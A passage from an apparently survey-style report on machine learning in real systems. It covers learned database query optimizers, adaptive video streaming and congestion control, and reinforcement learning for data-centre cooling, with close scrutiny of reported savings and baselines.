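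They also tested what happens when a database grows. They trained one copy of Bao on the film data with half the films removed, then ran it on the full data. One query took 8.4 seconds, compared with 0.35 seconds for a copy trained on all of it. A few queries got faster, by up to 1.9 times. PostgreSQL had refreshed the statistics that Bao's predictions depend on, but that was not enough to keep the network up to date.

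Newer systems have had mixed results. *RELOAD* (2026) reports running the film benchmark 1.55 times as fast as PostgreSQL and a simpler benchmark 1.18 times as fast. On TPC-DS, a standard test for data warehouses, it only matched PostgreSQL, and the rival learned systems were slower. *Practical MCTS-based Query Optimization* (2026) tried to revive two older systems, one of them HybridQO under its other name, HyperQO. HyperQO often fell back on PostgreSQL's own plan, and consulting it still added delay. On a harder version of the film benchmark, it produced no usable hints. The paper calls this a failure of deployment and does not treat it as evidence that the search method was bad.

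All of these results could understate or overstate how well learned optimizers perform on real workloads. Krid, Stoian and Kipf (2025) point out in *Redbench* that the usual benchmarks lack two features of those workloads. Companies run the same queries repeatedly, which should help a system that learns, and their mix of queries shifts over time, which should hurt it. Their benchmark copies the repetition patterns of real users of Redshift, Amazon's data warehouse, but uses queries from public benchmarks in place of the private originals.

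### What the vendors would accept

According to Marcus's slides, almost everyone the researchers spoke to at companies that sell databases said no to reinforcement learning. An hour of training before the system became useful was enough to end a customer trial, though Bao had advertised that same training time as a breakthrough. Exploring uncertain plans also sometimes slows a query without warning, and an engineer gets called at three in the morning. The companies were also reluctant to put one complicated piece of software inside another on a path that every query takes.

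Database companies have adopted learned optimizers that replace the online model with an offline search. The system tries alternative plans when nobody is waiting and caches the faster ones, which the database uses when the same query comes back. This works only for queries that repeat, but it removes the training delay and most of the risk, because the database never runs an untested plan for a customer.

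Offline time still costs money, so Marcus and collaborators built LimeQO to use it efficiently. In their example, four queries take 23, 21, 18 and 22 seconds with their default plans. With one particular hint, they take 43, 8, 10 and 32 seconds. Testing the hint takes 93 seconds in total and finds two improvements, which save 13 and 8 seconds each time those queries run again. The two runs that are slower than the default take up 75 of the 93 seconds.

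LimeQO treats the problem as a table with a row for each query and a column for each hint. Most of the cells are empty, and it fills them in by a method similar to the one that film services have used to predict ratings:

1. Run every query with its default plan and record the times.
2. Estimate the empty cells, on the assumption that queries which respond alike to one hint tend to respond alike to others. Mathematically, the table has low rank, so a few underlying factors account for most of it.
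3. Choose the cells that promise the largest saving for the time they would take to test.
4. Run those tests, and stop any run that takes longer than the query's best known plan. The stopped run still provides information, such as "more than 22 seconds".
5. Estimate the table again and repeat.

In a test on PostgreSQL, one hour of this process cut a workload's running time from three hours to one and a half. That is almost twice the improvement that the method behind Microsoft's QO-Advisor achieved in the same time, although Microsoft designed that method for a different system. If the workload repeats, the first repeat saves more time than the hour spent.

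Marcus now questions whether reinforcement learning belongs in query optimization. It may be better suited to the engine that executes the plan. The engine processes each query in a thousand or more small batches of rows, and a learned rule could choose how to process each batch. A bad choice would then affect only about a thousandth of a query, and the system would gather plenty of experience within seconds.

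### Microsoft's QO-Advisor

The best-documented deployment is in SCOPE, Microsoft's internal system for large-scale data processing. SCOPE runs hundreds of thousands of jobs a day, and more than 60% of them recur. Its optimizer has 256 rules, and engineers can switch most of them on or off, so Bao's approach of trying every combination is infeasible. Users had already been overriding the rules by hand in up to 9% of daily jobs.

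An earlier Microsoft project, *Steering Query Optimizers*, showed that better settings existed, with average savings in latency of 7% to 30% for some jobs. But the method sampled 1,000 random configurations for each job and ran the best ten, which cost too much, and nobody could explain why a winning configuration won. Zhang, Interlandi and colleagues (2022), in *Deploying a Steered Query Optimizer in Production at Microsoft*, describe the replacement, QO-Advisor. It changes at most one rule per job, and an offline pipeline runs once a day:

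1. For each recurring job, find the rules that could change its plan. There are about ten on average.
2. A contextual bandit picks one of those rules to flip, or leaves them all alone.
3. The optimizer recompiles the job with the flipped rule, and the pipeline drops the change if the estimated cost gets worse.
4. A test environment runs a sample job with and without the change.
5. A validation model, which is a simple linear regression, uses the amounts of data read and written to predict the saving in processing time. The change passes only if the predicted saving is at least 10%.
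6. SCOPE applies the surviving hint the next time the same kind of job arrives.

The bandit trains on the optimizer's estimated cost, which is a poor proxy for latency. When Zhang and colleagues tested 950 jobs with lower estimated costs, they found no real correlation between the estimated improvement and the change in latency. Over 40% of the jobs with the largest estimated gains ran slower. The estimates were still useful for screening out extremely slow plans. When the team flipped rules at random without using the estimates, some plans were so slow that the tests had not finished after three days, instead of the usual half a day.

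Noise also made validation difficult. When the team ran jobs ten times each with nothing changed, latency varied by more than 5% for over 90% of them. They therefore aimed to reduce total processing time, which varies less, and accepted less control over latency.

In a test environment, the hints cut total processing time by 14.3% and latency by 8.9% across one day's 70 matching jobs. About 80% of the jobs improved on each measure. The worst regressions were 15% in processing time and about 45% in latency. Of the jobs that the validation model predicted would save at least 10%, 85% did so and 91% saved something.

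Microsoft turned QO-Advisor on by default for this workload in November 2021. The system covered only some SCOPE workloads, and only about 5% of the distinct jobs in those workloads received a hint. If those jobs were of average size, a 14.3% saving on them would cut the workload's total processing time by about 0.7%, which may well be worthwhile at Microsoft's scale. In 2026, Tian still listed QO-Advisor among working systems but gave no newer figure for its coverage.

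### Alibaba's LOAM

Alibaba's system, LOAM, goes further because a neural network chooses the plan while the query waits. *Learned Query Optimizer in Alibaba MaxCompute* (Weng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes LOAM, which was built for a data warehouse that handles over 40 million queries a day across more than 100,000 customer databases. As in Bao, the existing optimizer generates several candidate plans under different settings. LOAM's network then predicts how much processor time each plan would use and picks the one with the lowest prediction.

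Identical queries in MaxCompute can differ by up to 50% in the computing resources they use, depending on how busy the machines are. LOAM therefore trains on records of machine load as well as plans, and assumes average load when predicting. It trains only on plans that customers' queries have already used, because running extra candidates would take too much computation. Those plans differ systematically from the candidates LOAM must evaluate. To correct for this, LOAM also trains a second network to distinguish the two groups, and adjusts the main network until the second one can't. Without this step, the saving on the best project fell from 30% to about 7%, and a 10% saving on another project became an 8% loss.

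The headline figure of "up to 30%" comes from the best of five test projects. Simple rules first excluded 59.5% of all projects, mostly because they had too few past queries or their tables did not last long enough. The team drew 30 projects at random from the rest, chose the five with the most room for improvement, and replayed their queries in a test environment. Three of the five saved 10%, 23% and 30%, and the other two saved essentially nothing. Even on the project that saved 10%, 14% of the queries got slower, while 27% got noticeably faster.

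Weng and colleagues estimate that about 4% of all projects, or roughly 4,000, would save at least 10%. They multiplied the 40.5% of projects that pass the rules by the success rate of three in 30. They call the estimate conservative because LOAM tries only a few kinds of candidate plan. But three successes in 30 could come from a true rate as low as 2% or as high as 27%, so the real share might be anywhere from about 1% to 11%.

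Alibaba's engineers set a number, N, and LOAM runs only on the N MaxCompute projects that a second model ranks as most promising. Weng and colleagues don't publish N, so the share of Alibaba's queries that LOAM plans is unknown.

At least one of the objections that stopped Marcus's pitch doesn't apply to LOAM. Its predictions take 0.1 to 0.5 seconds per query, which would be too slow for a short lookup but added less than 1% to the running time of the long test queries. In tests by Lehmann and colleagues, Bao's extra planning came to more than a quarter of the running time. A learned optimizer on the live path makes the most sense for long-running queries.

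### Adding to an optimizer or replacing it

Tian's survey describes industry as still hesitant to adopt learned query optimizers, despite rapidly growing research. Production databases are far more complicated than prototypes, engineers need to be able to explain and debug a plan, and training costs money. Regressions are another major obstacle. Zhang and colleagues write from experience that if even 1% of SCOPE's jobs got slower, the complaints could overwhelm the team that runs it.

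Tian calls the replacement of an entire optimizer a "heart transplant", and the addition of learning to an existing one a "pacemaker". Only pacemakers have had much commercial success:

| System | Feature | What it adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft SQL Server | Cardinality estimation feedback | How strongly the optimizer assumes that conditions are correlated, for queries that repeat |
| Microsoft SQL Server | Degree of parallelism feedback | How many threads a repeating query uses |
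| Google BigQuery | History-based optimizations | Join choices and parallelism, based on earlier runs |
| Amazon Redshift | Automated materialized views | Which partial results to compute in advance and store |
| Databricks | Predictive Optimization | How to collect and maintain statistics about tables |

Some of these are "learned" only in a loose sense. SQL Server's cardinality feedback, for example, compares its estimates with the real row counts and switches between assuming that conditions are independent, partly correlated or fully correlated. This is useful and directly addresses the Paris-and-France problem, but it is very different from a neural network that builds plans. Tian also works for one of the companies whose optimizer such a network would replace, but the survey's account agrees with that of Marcus, who had good reason to hope for the opposite.

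On the displacement scale, QO-Advisor and the features in the table are at level 1 because they tune or advise an optimizer that people wrote. LOAM reaches level 2 in the projects where it runs because its network makes the final choice of plan. Nobody has publicly reported a Neo-style optimizer in production, so the original goal is still at level 0.

### Language models as rewriters

Tian considers using large language models inside the optimizer experimental at best. A database must plan queries quickly and handle the same query correctly and consistently, whereas a language model is slow, expensive and variable. These objections apply to a model that plans live queries, but much less to one that works offline and has its output checked by something else.

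In *Leveraging Query Optimizers to Verify Soundness of LLM-Based Query Rewrites*, Narasayya and Chaudhuri (2026) at Microsoft asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 to rewrite 116 queries from four SQL Server customers to run faster. Among rewrites that returned the same results on the customer's current data, the best rewrite of each query cut its running time by a median of 29%.

Two queries that return the same results on today's data may still differ on other data. To check whether a rewrite is equivalent to the original query, Narasayya and Chaudhuri used SQL Server's optimizer, the same one they were trying to help. It has more than 325 rules for transforming a query without changing its meaning. Their checker lists the forms that the rules can reach from each query. If any form appears in both lists, the queries are equivalent. Otherwise the checker returns "unknown".

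The checker confirmed 37% of more than 3,100 rewrites, while an existing tool based on formal logic confirmed none of those for real customer queries. But the confirmed rewrites were mostly the less valuable ones. When only confirmed rewrites were allowed, the median saving on customer queries fell from 29% to 2%, although the top tenth of queries still saved at least 63%. Stronger models may produce better rewrites, but the checker will still reject any that its rules cannot confirm.

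Some of the rejected rewrites are correct, but the optimizer lacks the rule needed to prove it. Narasayya and Chaudhuri found one such rule by studying the models' output. It merges two nearly identical subqueries that group their rows differently, so the database reads the data once instead of twice. If engineers can prove that such a rule is always valid, they can add it to the optimizer by hand, and every customer's queries can use it without a language model.

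## Video streaming and network congestion control

Researchers at Stanford tested learned video streaming in a randomised trial on members of the public who did not know which method was choosing their picture quality. This was stricter than most tests of learned query optimizers, which replayed benchmark queries.

A streaming service cuts each video into chunks of a few seconds and stores every chunk at several bitrates. A higher bitrate means a better picture and a larger file. The player downloads chunks into a buffer while it plays the video, and an adaptive bitrate (ABR) algorithm chooses the version of each chunk. On a connection that carries 4 megabits per second, a two-second chunk at 5.5 megabits per second holds 11 megabits and takes 2.75 seconds to arrive, so the buffer shrinks by 0.75 seconds. The 0.2 megabit-per-second version arrives in 0.1 seconds and the buffer grows by 1.9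 seconds, but the picture is poor. If the buffer runs out, the video stalls. The algorithm has to choose a version before the connection's speed over the next few seconds can be measured.

BBA, a hand-built buffer-based rule, chooses a bitrate from the amount of video in the buffer, without predicting network speed. In one common setting, it fetches the lowest bitrate when the buffer holds less than 5 seconds of video and the highest when it holds more than 15. In between, the highest bitrate it allows rises steadily as the buffer fills. Model predictive control (MPC), also hand-built, forecasts network speed by averaging the speeds of the last five downloads, then picks the best sequence of bitrates for the next five chunks. A cautious variant, RobustMPC, lowers the forecast when recent forecasts have been wrong.

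### Pensieve

In 2017, Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh (2017), in *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve*, replaced such rules with a neural network trained by RL. Pensieve's network reads the buffer level, recent download speeds and the sizes of the next chunk's versions, and chooses a bitrate. Its reward for a video is

score = total quality − μ × seconds stalled − total change in quality between chunks

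In the simplest version, quality is the bitrate in megabits per second, and μ, the penalty per second of stalling, is 4.3. One second of stalling therefore cancels out the quality score of a chunk at 4.3 megabits per second, the test video's top bitrate.

Training on real video players would have been slow, so the team wrote a simulator that replays recorded network speeds. For each chunk it computes

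new buffer = max(0, old buffer − chunk size ÷ recorded speed) + chunk length

Pensieve could train on 100 hours of video this way in 10 minutes. On emulated broadband and mobile networks, it scored 12% to 25% higher than the best existing method, and came within 9.6% to 14.3% of a planner that was given the future network speeds.

The test on real networks was much smaller. The team played one 193-second video ten times with each method on each of three networks: a mobile network, a café's Wi-Fi and a link between Shanghai and Boston. Pensieve performed best, but on only about 1.6 hours of video per method.

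### The Puffer trial

Stanford's Puffer is a free website that streams live American television. Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2020), in *Learning in situ*, assigned each viewing session at random to one of several algorithms. They streamed 38.6 years of video to 63,508 users between January 2019 and February 2020. The main comparison covered about eight months of that period, with 637,189 streams and 13.1 years of video split among five algorithms:

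| Algorithm | How it chooses | Time stalled | Picture quality | Variation in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | Learned forecast, classical planner | 0.13% | 16.64 dB | 0.74 dB |
| MPC | Hand-built forecast and planner | 0.22% | 16.61 dB | 0.79 dB |
| BBA | Hand-built buffer rule | 0.19% | 16.56 dB | 1.11 dB |
| Pensieve | Neural network trained by RL | 0.17% | 16.26 dB | 1.05 dB |
| RobustMPC | Cautious forecast, hand-built planner | 0.12% | 16.01 dB | 0.98 dB |

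Pensieve stalled slightly less than BBA, but the difference could easily be chance, because the margin of error on each algorithm's stall rate was between 13% and 21%. Its picture quality, measured by SSIM (how closely the compressed picture matches the original), was clearly worse. Fugu was the only algorithm that consistently beat BBA on both stalls and picture quality, and it stalled for roughly two seconds less per hour of viewing.

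Fugu is Yan and colleagues' own design, and it uses learning for only one part of the job:

1. A neural network estimates how long each version of a chunk would take to arrive. It uses the last eight chunks, the proposed file size and statistics from the server's network connection, and gives a probability for each of 21 ranges of time.
2. A classical planner, the same kind that MPC uses, weighs quality against the risk of a stall over the next five chunks.
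3. The server sends the first chunk in the plan, measures how long it took, and plans again.

Each forecast can be checked within seconds, and ordinary viewing supplies the training data. When Yan and colleagues made the neural network output a single time instead of probabilities, viewers spent five times as long stalled. Replacing the network with a linear model made stalls 2.5 times worse. Retraining daily made no measurable difference, even compared with copies up to 11 months old, so the drift that Tan warns about was not a problem on Puffer over that period.

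The trial has some weaknesses as a test of Pensieve. The team that ran it also built the winning algorithm, although random assignment and weekly publication of the data limit how much this could have biased the result. Pensieve also optimised for high bitrate, while the other four algorithms received the SSIM score of every version of the video in advance. Yan and colleagues asked Pensieve's developers for advice, trained six versions of Pensieve and used the best, but they could not make it optimise SSIM.

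### Why simulation misled

The same algorithms ranked differently in emulation, where Pensieve stalled the least. Yan and colleagues also trained a copy of Fugu in the emulator, and on the live site it did far worse than every other algorithm.

Part of the explanation is that stalls are rare and concentrated. Only 4% of the streams stalled, and slow connections accounted for 14% of viewing time but 83% of the stalls. Network speeds and viewing times are heavy-tailed, so a few extreme cases make up much of the total. A modest set of recordings or a short live test can miss these cases. Yan and colleagues calculated that it takes about two years of video to tell apart two algorithms whose true performance differs by 15%. This makes RL on live viewers very slow, because noise hides the effect of a slightly different action.

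Pensieve was also trained on recordings from networks whose speeds differed markedly from Puffer's. To test whether this explained its poor performance, Yan and colleagues retrained it on recordings from Puffer. It improved, but over a month of live streaming it was still significantly worse than BBA and Fugu.

Recordings from the right network can mislead because the speeds in them depend partly on the algorithm that was running at the time. A connection takes a while to reach full speed, so an algorithm that requests small files measures a lower speed than one that requests large files on the same line. The simulator's formula assumes that the speed would have been the same whatever file the new algorithm requested. *CausalSim* (Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues, 2022) corrects this using data from Puffer, which assigned algorithms to viewers at random. Because of the random assignment,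 the underlying networks should be alike in every group, and systematic differences in measured speed must come from the algorithms.

Alomar and colleagues then used their corrected simulator to tune BOLA1, a hand-built rule that had stalled far more than BBA. On the live site, the tuned rule stalled 0.7 times as much as BBA, with similar picture quality. An ordinary simulator had predicted that it would stall 1.34 times as much as BBA, so an engineer who trusted that prediction would have rejected the better settings.

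Still, a policy trained in simulation eventually won on Puffer. Patel, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argued in *Plume* that RL policies had been trained on the wrong mixture of network recordings, since most come from fast connections where almost any choice works. Their method groups the recordings by their characteristics and trains more often on the groups that improve the policy most. Their RL policy, Gelato, ran on Puffer from October 2022 to October 2023, in a comparison that covered 58.9 years of video and more than 200,000 viewers. It stalled 81% less than BBA and 78% less than a version of Fugu trained years earlier, with better picture quality than either.

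Gelato's result shows that RL trained in simulation can beat a good hand-built rule on the real internet, contrary to the simplest reading of the 2020 trial. The rebalanced training explains only part of this result, since a copy of Gelato trained on randomly chosen recordings still had 45% fewer stalls than the tuned BOLA1. Gelato might do less well elsewhere, because Puffer is a single university service. Stanford University's *Puffer* site still describes it as a research project.

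### Facebook's test

Facebook tried RL on a much larger audience in a project led by Mao, who had also led Pensieve. *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a policy trained in simulation on more than 100,000 recordings from Facebook's web video player. In a week-long comparison with the company's existing rule, over more than 30 million viewing sessions, the policy raised the average bitrate by 1.6% and reduced stalls by 0.4%. On slow connections, it raised bitrate by 5.9% and reduced stalls by 2.4%.

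Mao and colleagues called the overall gains modest and attributed this mostly to an audience of desktop and laptop users with good connections. Yan and colleagues noted that the change in stalls was within statistical noise. However, the RL policy was tested against a rule that Facebook's engineers had tuned for their own service, a harder baseline than most academic tests use.

Facebook did not put the neural network itself into the player. The team noticed that its choices followed nearly straight lines, and fitted a formula with three constants:

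target bitrate = a × predicted speed + b × seconds in buffer + c

The player then chooses the highest available bitrate below the target. Engineers can read and check this rule, and it runs in the viewer's browser. In simulation, converting the neural network to this rule increased stalls by 0.8% on average and by 8.9% at the 95th percentile. When the team used RL to train a linear rule directly, it did worse than Facebook's existing rule. RL therefore served as an offline search here, in which the team trained a large network and then reduced it to a small formula. Mao and colleagues conceded that tuning such a simple rule directly with other search methods was more practical than using RL.

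For that week, the learned rule was a level 2 replacement. Mao and colleagues do not say whether Facebook kept it.

### Congestion control

Video servers, like all internet senders, have to decide how fast to send data. Sending too fast causes queues and packet loss in the network, while sending too slowly wastes capacity. CUBIC, the most widely installed congestion control algorithm, increases the amount of data in flight until a packet is lost, then cuts it by 30%. BBR, which Google developed, estimates the path's capacity from the rate at which data arrives and the shortest round trip it has seen. Although BBR measures the network constantly, it counts as hand-engineered because engineers wrote its rules.

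Aurora and Orca both apply RL to congestion control. Aurora's policy, trained in a simulator, sets the sending rate directly. Orca keeps CUBIC running and uses an RL agent to adjust CUBIC's choices at intervals, much as Bao steers an existing query optimizer.

The tests of both systems sent one connection along one path, so they showed whether an algorithm could fill a link but not whether it would share the link with other connections. In *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control*, Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis (2025) examined sharing by running 6,270 connections over emulated networks. They left out Aurora because it had done poorly in their earlier study, especially when connections competed. When two identical Orca connections shared a bottleneck with a medium-sized queue, one consistently took more than twice as much capacity as the other. Astraea, a newer system whose reward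 includes fairness, shared capacity well at round-trip times of 10 to 140 milliseconds, the range it was trained on, but less well at 160 to 200 milliseconds.

The hand-built algorithms had faults too. BBR's third version shared bandwidth unfairly when the queue was large. The learned algorithms filled links while mostly keeping delays low, and they performed well under random packet loss. But they all did worse than CUBIC and BBR when capacity and delay changed during a connection, which is a serious weakness on mobile networks.

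No public measurement shows a learned algorithm carrying a significant share of internet traffic. In a 2019 census, Mishra and Sun found BBR on 22% of the 20,000 most popular websites, estimated that it carried over 40% of traffic, and predicted that it would overtake CUBIC. *Keeping an Eye on Congestion Control in the Wild with Nebby* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2024) found that BBR's share of sites had shrunk. It also found that about 6% of sites, including Apple's and Hulu's, used an undocumented family of algorithms. A learned method could be among them, but nobody has reported one. In late 2026, according to the software company Fora Soft, CUBIC was the default on Linux, Windows and macOS, and Google used BBR's third version across its own servers. Learned congestion control is therefore at level 0 on the public evidence.

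### Policies written by language models

Since 2025, several groups have asked language models to write congestion control code instead of training a network to make the decisions. This avoids running a model for every packet, but the code has to work inside an operating system. Dwivedula and colleagues used PolicySmith to generate 100 congestion control rules for the Linux kernel. A far smaller share compiled than of the cache rules, 92% of which had compiled on the first attempt, and the team used one emulated link to test those that compiled. *Congestion Control System Optimization with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models struggle to write a complete algorithm from scratch. The researchers therefore gave them BBR's source code and asked them to modify the version in Microsoft's MsQuic, which runs outside the kernel and is easier to test. *Toward Non-Expert Customized Congestion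 Control* (2026) describes a system that turns a non-expert's requirements into kernel code and calls it a first exploratory step.

*ReForge* (He and Liu, 2026) keeps a pool of existing video bitrate algorithms unchanged and lets a language model rewrite only the rules for choosing among them. When a new kind of network appears, the model proposes a revision, which ReForge accepts only if performance in a simulated replay improves overall and does not get worse on any network it already serves. This is a sensible guard against regressions, but it depends on the simulator. If the replay assumes that recorded speeds would stay the same under different bitrate choices, it could reject good revisions and approve bad ones, as the ordinary simulator would have done with BOLA1.

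## Data-centre cooling

Servers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. Most large data centres carry it away with air and water:

1. Fans in air-handling units blow cold air into the aisles in front of the server racks.
2. The air passes through the servers, leaves hot at the back and returns to the units, where it gives up its heat to pipes of cold water.
3. Pumps send the warmed water to a chiller, a large refrigeration machine that moves the heat into a second loop of water.
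4. The second loop runs to cooling towers outside, where some of the water evaporates and takes the heat with it.

In cold weather, the cooling towers can often cool the data centre without the chiller's compressors. Running the towers harder uses more power, but the chiller then uses less because it can release its heat into colder water.

Engineers control a cooling plant through set points, which are target values such as 7 °C for the water leaving a chiller. A simple feedback controller, usually PID (proportional-integral-derivative), opens a valve or speeds up a fan until the sensor shows that value. A hand-written set of rules, the sequence of operations, chooses the set points and decides when to start or stop each machine. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) shows why good rules are hard to write. In its data,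 two chillers used more power than one when the load was about 200 tons of cooling (a ton is roughly 3.5 kilowatts), but less than one at 800 tons. The plant in the study had 12 settings, which gave about 10 million combinations even with only four values for each continuous setting, and the best combination changed with the weather and the load.

The usual measure of a data centre's energy efficiency is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.5, every 100 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of computing needs another 50 kWh for cooling, power conversion and other overheads.

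### Google's system

Google began applying machine learning to cooling in about 2014. Its first publicised system only gave advice, as Evans and Gao (2016) explained in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*:

1. Engineers trained a group of neural networks on records from thousands of sensors, including temperatures, power, pump speeds and set points, to predict the building's future PUE.
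2. They trained two more groups to predict temperature and pressure over the next hour.
3. The system looked for actions with a low predicted PUE and used the other networks to check that they stayed within operating limits.
4. Operators reviewed the recommendations and carried them out.

The team turned the system's recommendations on and then off in a live data centre, and PUE dropped sharply and then jumped back up. Evans and Gao reported a 40% cut in cooling energy, though they wrote "up to 40 percent" in one paragraph and "consistently" in another. An on/off test is a good design because it compares the building with itself, but their graph covered one typical day, which includes little of a year's weather.

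A 40% cut in cooling energy reduces a data centre's total electricity use by much less. Evans and Gao equated the 40% cut with a 15% cut in overhead, which implies that cooling made up about three eighths of the overhead. They did not publish the site's PUE, but Electronics Cooling, a trade magazine, put Google's average at 1.12 in 2016. At that value, 100 kWh of computing comes with 12 kWh of overhead, so a 15% cut in overhead would save 1.8 kWh, or 1.6% of the 112 kWh total. At a PUE of 1.54, the average in a 2025 industry survey, the same 15% cut would save about 5%. In a building that spends 30% to 40% of all its energy on cooling, a range often quoted for typical data centres, a 40% cut in cooling energy would save 12% to 16% of the total.

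Google's saving was therefore small as a percentage, though valuable on a bill of that size. If every Google site had achieved it, the company's average PUE would have fallen from 1.12 to about 1.10. According to Electronics Cooling, the average was still around 1.12 two years later, which suggests that the saving had not spread across the whole fleet, although new buildings in warmer places could have offset part of it.

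Operators told the developers that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, so Google let the system act directly (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*). Every five minutes, it collects readings from thousands of sensors, predicts the energy use of many possible actions, and sends the best permitted one to the data centre. Over nine months, the saving in energy used per ton of cooling grew from 12% to about 30%, compared with the data centres' performance before AI control began.

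Gamble and Gao credited the growth to training data, which rose from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million. The weather may also have contributed, since the nine months included a winter and an operator singled out the system's use of winter conditions to produce colder water. Gamble and Gao did not explain how their comparison allowed for the season. The 30% figure is therefore weaker evidence than the on/off test of 2016, even though the later system did more.

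It is also unclear whether Google's controller used reinforcement learning (RL). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as RL without a public primary source, because it could equally have used model predictive control (MPC), as the hand-built MPC algorithm for video does. Luo and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google and DeepMind, describe their own RL algorithm as similar to Google's. Either way, Google's controller is an online model.

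### A server floor and two chiller plants

Google's 2016 and 2018 announcements were blog posts with few details. Later that year, another Google team published a fuller account of a smaller experiment. Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, controlled the fans and water valves of the air-handling units on one server floor. Their system worked as follows:

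1. For three hours, it changed every fan and valve at random within a safe range.
2. It fitted a linear model that predicts temperatures and pressures from recent readings of nearby sensors and units.
3. Every 30 seconds, it used that model for MPC, choosing the settings that would hold conditions near their targets with little power and water.

The data-centre floor cost about 7% more to run with a model trained on a week of ordinary operation than with one trained on three hours of random changes to the settings, even though the first model had 56 times as much data. The existing controllers had kept conditions so steady that the week's records barely showed what would happen if a setting changed.

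Lazic and colleagues then ran their controller for a day and compared it with a week of hand-tuned PID control, matching periods by water temperature and server load. The PID controllers were cheaper when the water was cool and the load was low, and the learned controller was cheaper in all other conditions. The learned controller's overall score was 18% better, but the score was a proxy metric that it had been built to optimise. It saved 6% in dollars with the same temperature targets, and about 9% when it regulated the temperature in front of the servers, which the PID controllers influenced only indirectly. Lazic and colleagues wrote that precise figures would need longer experiments.

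The best-designed trial took place outside data centres. Luo and colleagues worked with Trane, which supplies building-management systems, to control chiller plants at a university and at a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, their system, BCOOLER, ran the plant on alternate days and Trane's rules ran it on the others. The researchers discarded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and loads. Under BCOOLER, the plant used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

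Every five minutes, BCOOLER generates up to 100,000 cooling settings. Ten neural networks predict each setting's energy use and its effect on 24 sensor readings that must stay within limits. The system drops any setting likely to break a limit, allowing a wider margin where the networks disagree. It then usually picks the setting with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for disagreement. About 5% of the time, it tries a promising but uncertain setting to gather data. The networks retrain every day.

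Luo and colleagues are unusually open about what went wrong:

- At first, the networks ignored the settings. Trane's rules had made the same choices so regularly that a network could predict energy use from the weather and load alone. The team dealt with this partly by choosing the inputs by hand, and partly by training only on data from BCOOLER's own control, although they had about ten times as much from Trane's rules.
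- Facility managers knew an unsafe situation when they saw one, but had never had to write down every limit as a formula. Some limits conflicted, which left BCOOLER with no permitted action.
- Sensors drifted out of calibration, and equipment became less efficient as dirt and scale built up.
- Chillers must not start or stop more than once every two hours, but the networks looked only 15 minutes ahead. The team wrote rules to choose the number of chillers.

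BCOOLER was partly hand-engineered. Its energy savings grew during the trial, but Luo and colleagues could not tell whether this came from more data, software fixes or autumn weather. They had too little time to test which of their changes mattered.

### Training in simulation and from records

Many of Meta's data centres have no chiller in the main loop. They draw in outside air, spray it with water when it is too hot or dry, and blow it down to the servers. Airflow is the most important setting because it determines fan power and how much air needs treatment. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes an RL system that has directly set the airflow in one pilot region since 2021.

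Meta built a physics-based simulator to train the system because a mistake in a live data centre could cause a loss of power (Meta, 2022). Each training run starts from a real past situation and tries many airflows. The simulator calculates the results, and the system learns from the best ones. Meta reports that the pilot cut fan energy by 20% and water use by 4% on average while keeping temperatures within limits.

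Fan savings of that size require only a modest cut in airflow, because a fan's power rises with roughly the cube of its speed. If airflow is proportional to speed, a 7% reduction saves about 20% of the energy, since 0.93³ is 0.80. The pilot's baseline was the set point from Meta's existing building-management system, which used simple logic with a few inputs. Meta does not describe switching between the two systems to compare them, so its trial is less convincing than BCOOLER's.

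Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that simulation is a good way to train RL for cooling. They argue that accurate simulators of server rooms are costly to build and never match reality exactly, and that RL trained in them has had hardly any success in real data centres. Meta's pilot is a counterexample, though one company's standard building design may be easier to simulate accurately than an arbitrary server room. It is also easier to simulate than the public internet, where Pensieve's training went wrong.

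Zhan and colleagues trained their system on past records from a commercial data centre and built some physics into the neural network. The reward subtracts the cube of each fan's speed, a charge for opening water valves, and a penalty for heat:

heat penalty = ln(1 + e^(temperature − limit))

At 5 degrees below the limit, the penalty is less than 0.01. At the limit it is about 0.7, and at 5 degrees above it is about 5. The system therefore gains almost nothing by overcooling the room but is penalised heavily for overheating it. Zhan and colleagues report energy savings of 14% to 21% with no safety violations in 2,000 hours of tests on live air-cooling units. These tests ran far longer than the three hours that Lazic and colleagues spent on exploration, and they needed no random changes in a working server room.

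Results from live plants deserve more weight than forecasts. *New software could cut cooling energy use by 25% in data centers* (Tkacik, 2026) describes a Penn State system that trains an agent in a virtual data centre. The forecast saving is about twice BCOOLER's better result, but BCOOLER achieved that result in a real building, against rules that engineers had just improved.

### Baselines

The published savings are not comparable, because each refers to a different part of the cooling system:

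| System | Compared with | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|
| Google's recommendations | The same site with recommendations off | 40% of cooling energy |
| Google's direct control | Performance before AI control | 12%, growing to about 30%, in energy per ton of cooling |
| Lazic and colleagues | Hand-tuned PID controllers | About 9% of the server floor's cooling cost |
| BCOOLER | Trane's rules, on alternate days | About 9% and 13% of chiller-plant energy |
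| Meta's pilot | The building system's own airflow set point | 20% of fan energy and 4% of water |

Engineers had retuned Trane's rules to prepare the sites for the trial, so Luo and colleagues expect bigger savings at an average plant. But those rules kept the set point for the water returning from the cooling towers constant, and part of BCOOLER's gain came from varying it, which better rules could also do. ASHRAE, an American society of heating and cooling engineers, publishes Guideline 36, a collection of control sequences that adjust set points as demand changes. None of the five systems in the table was compared with it, so it is unclear how much of the savings came from learning rather than from replacing outdated rules.

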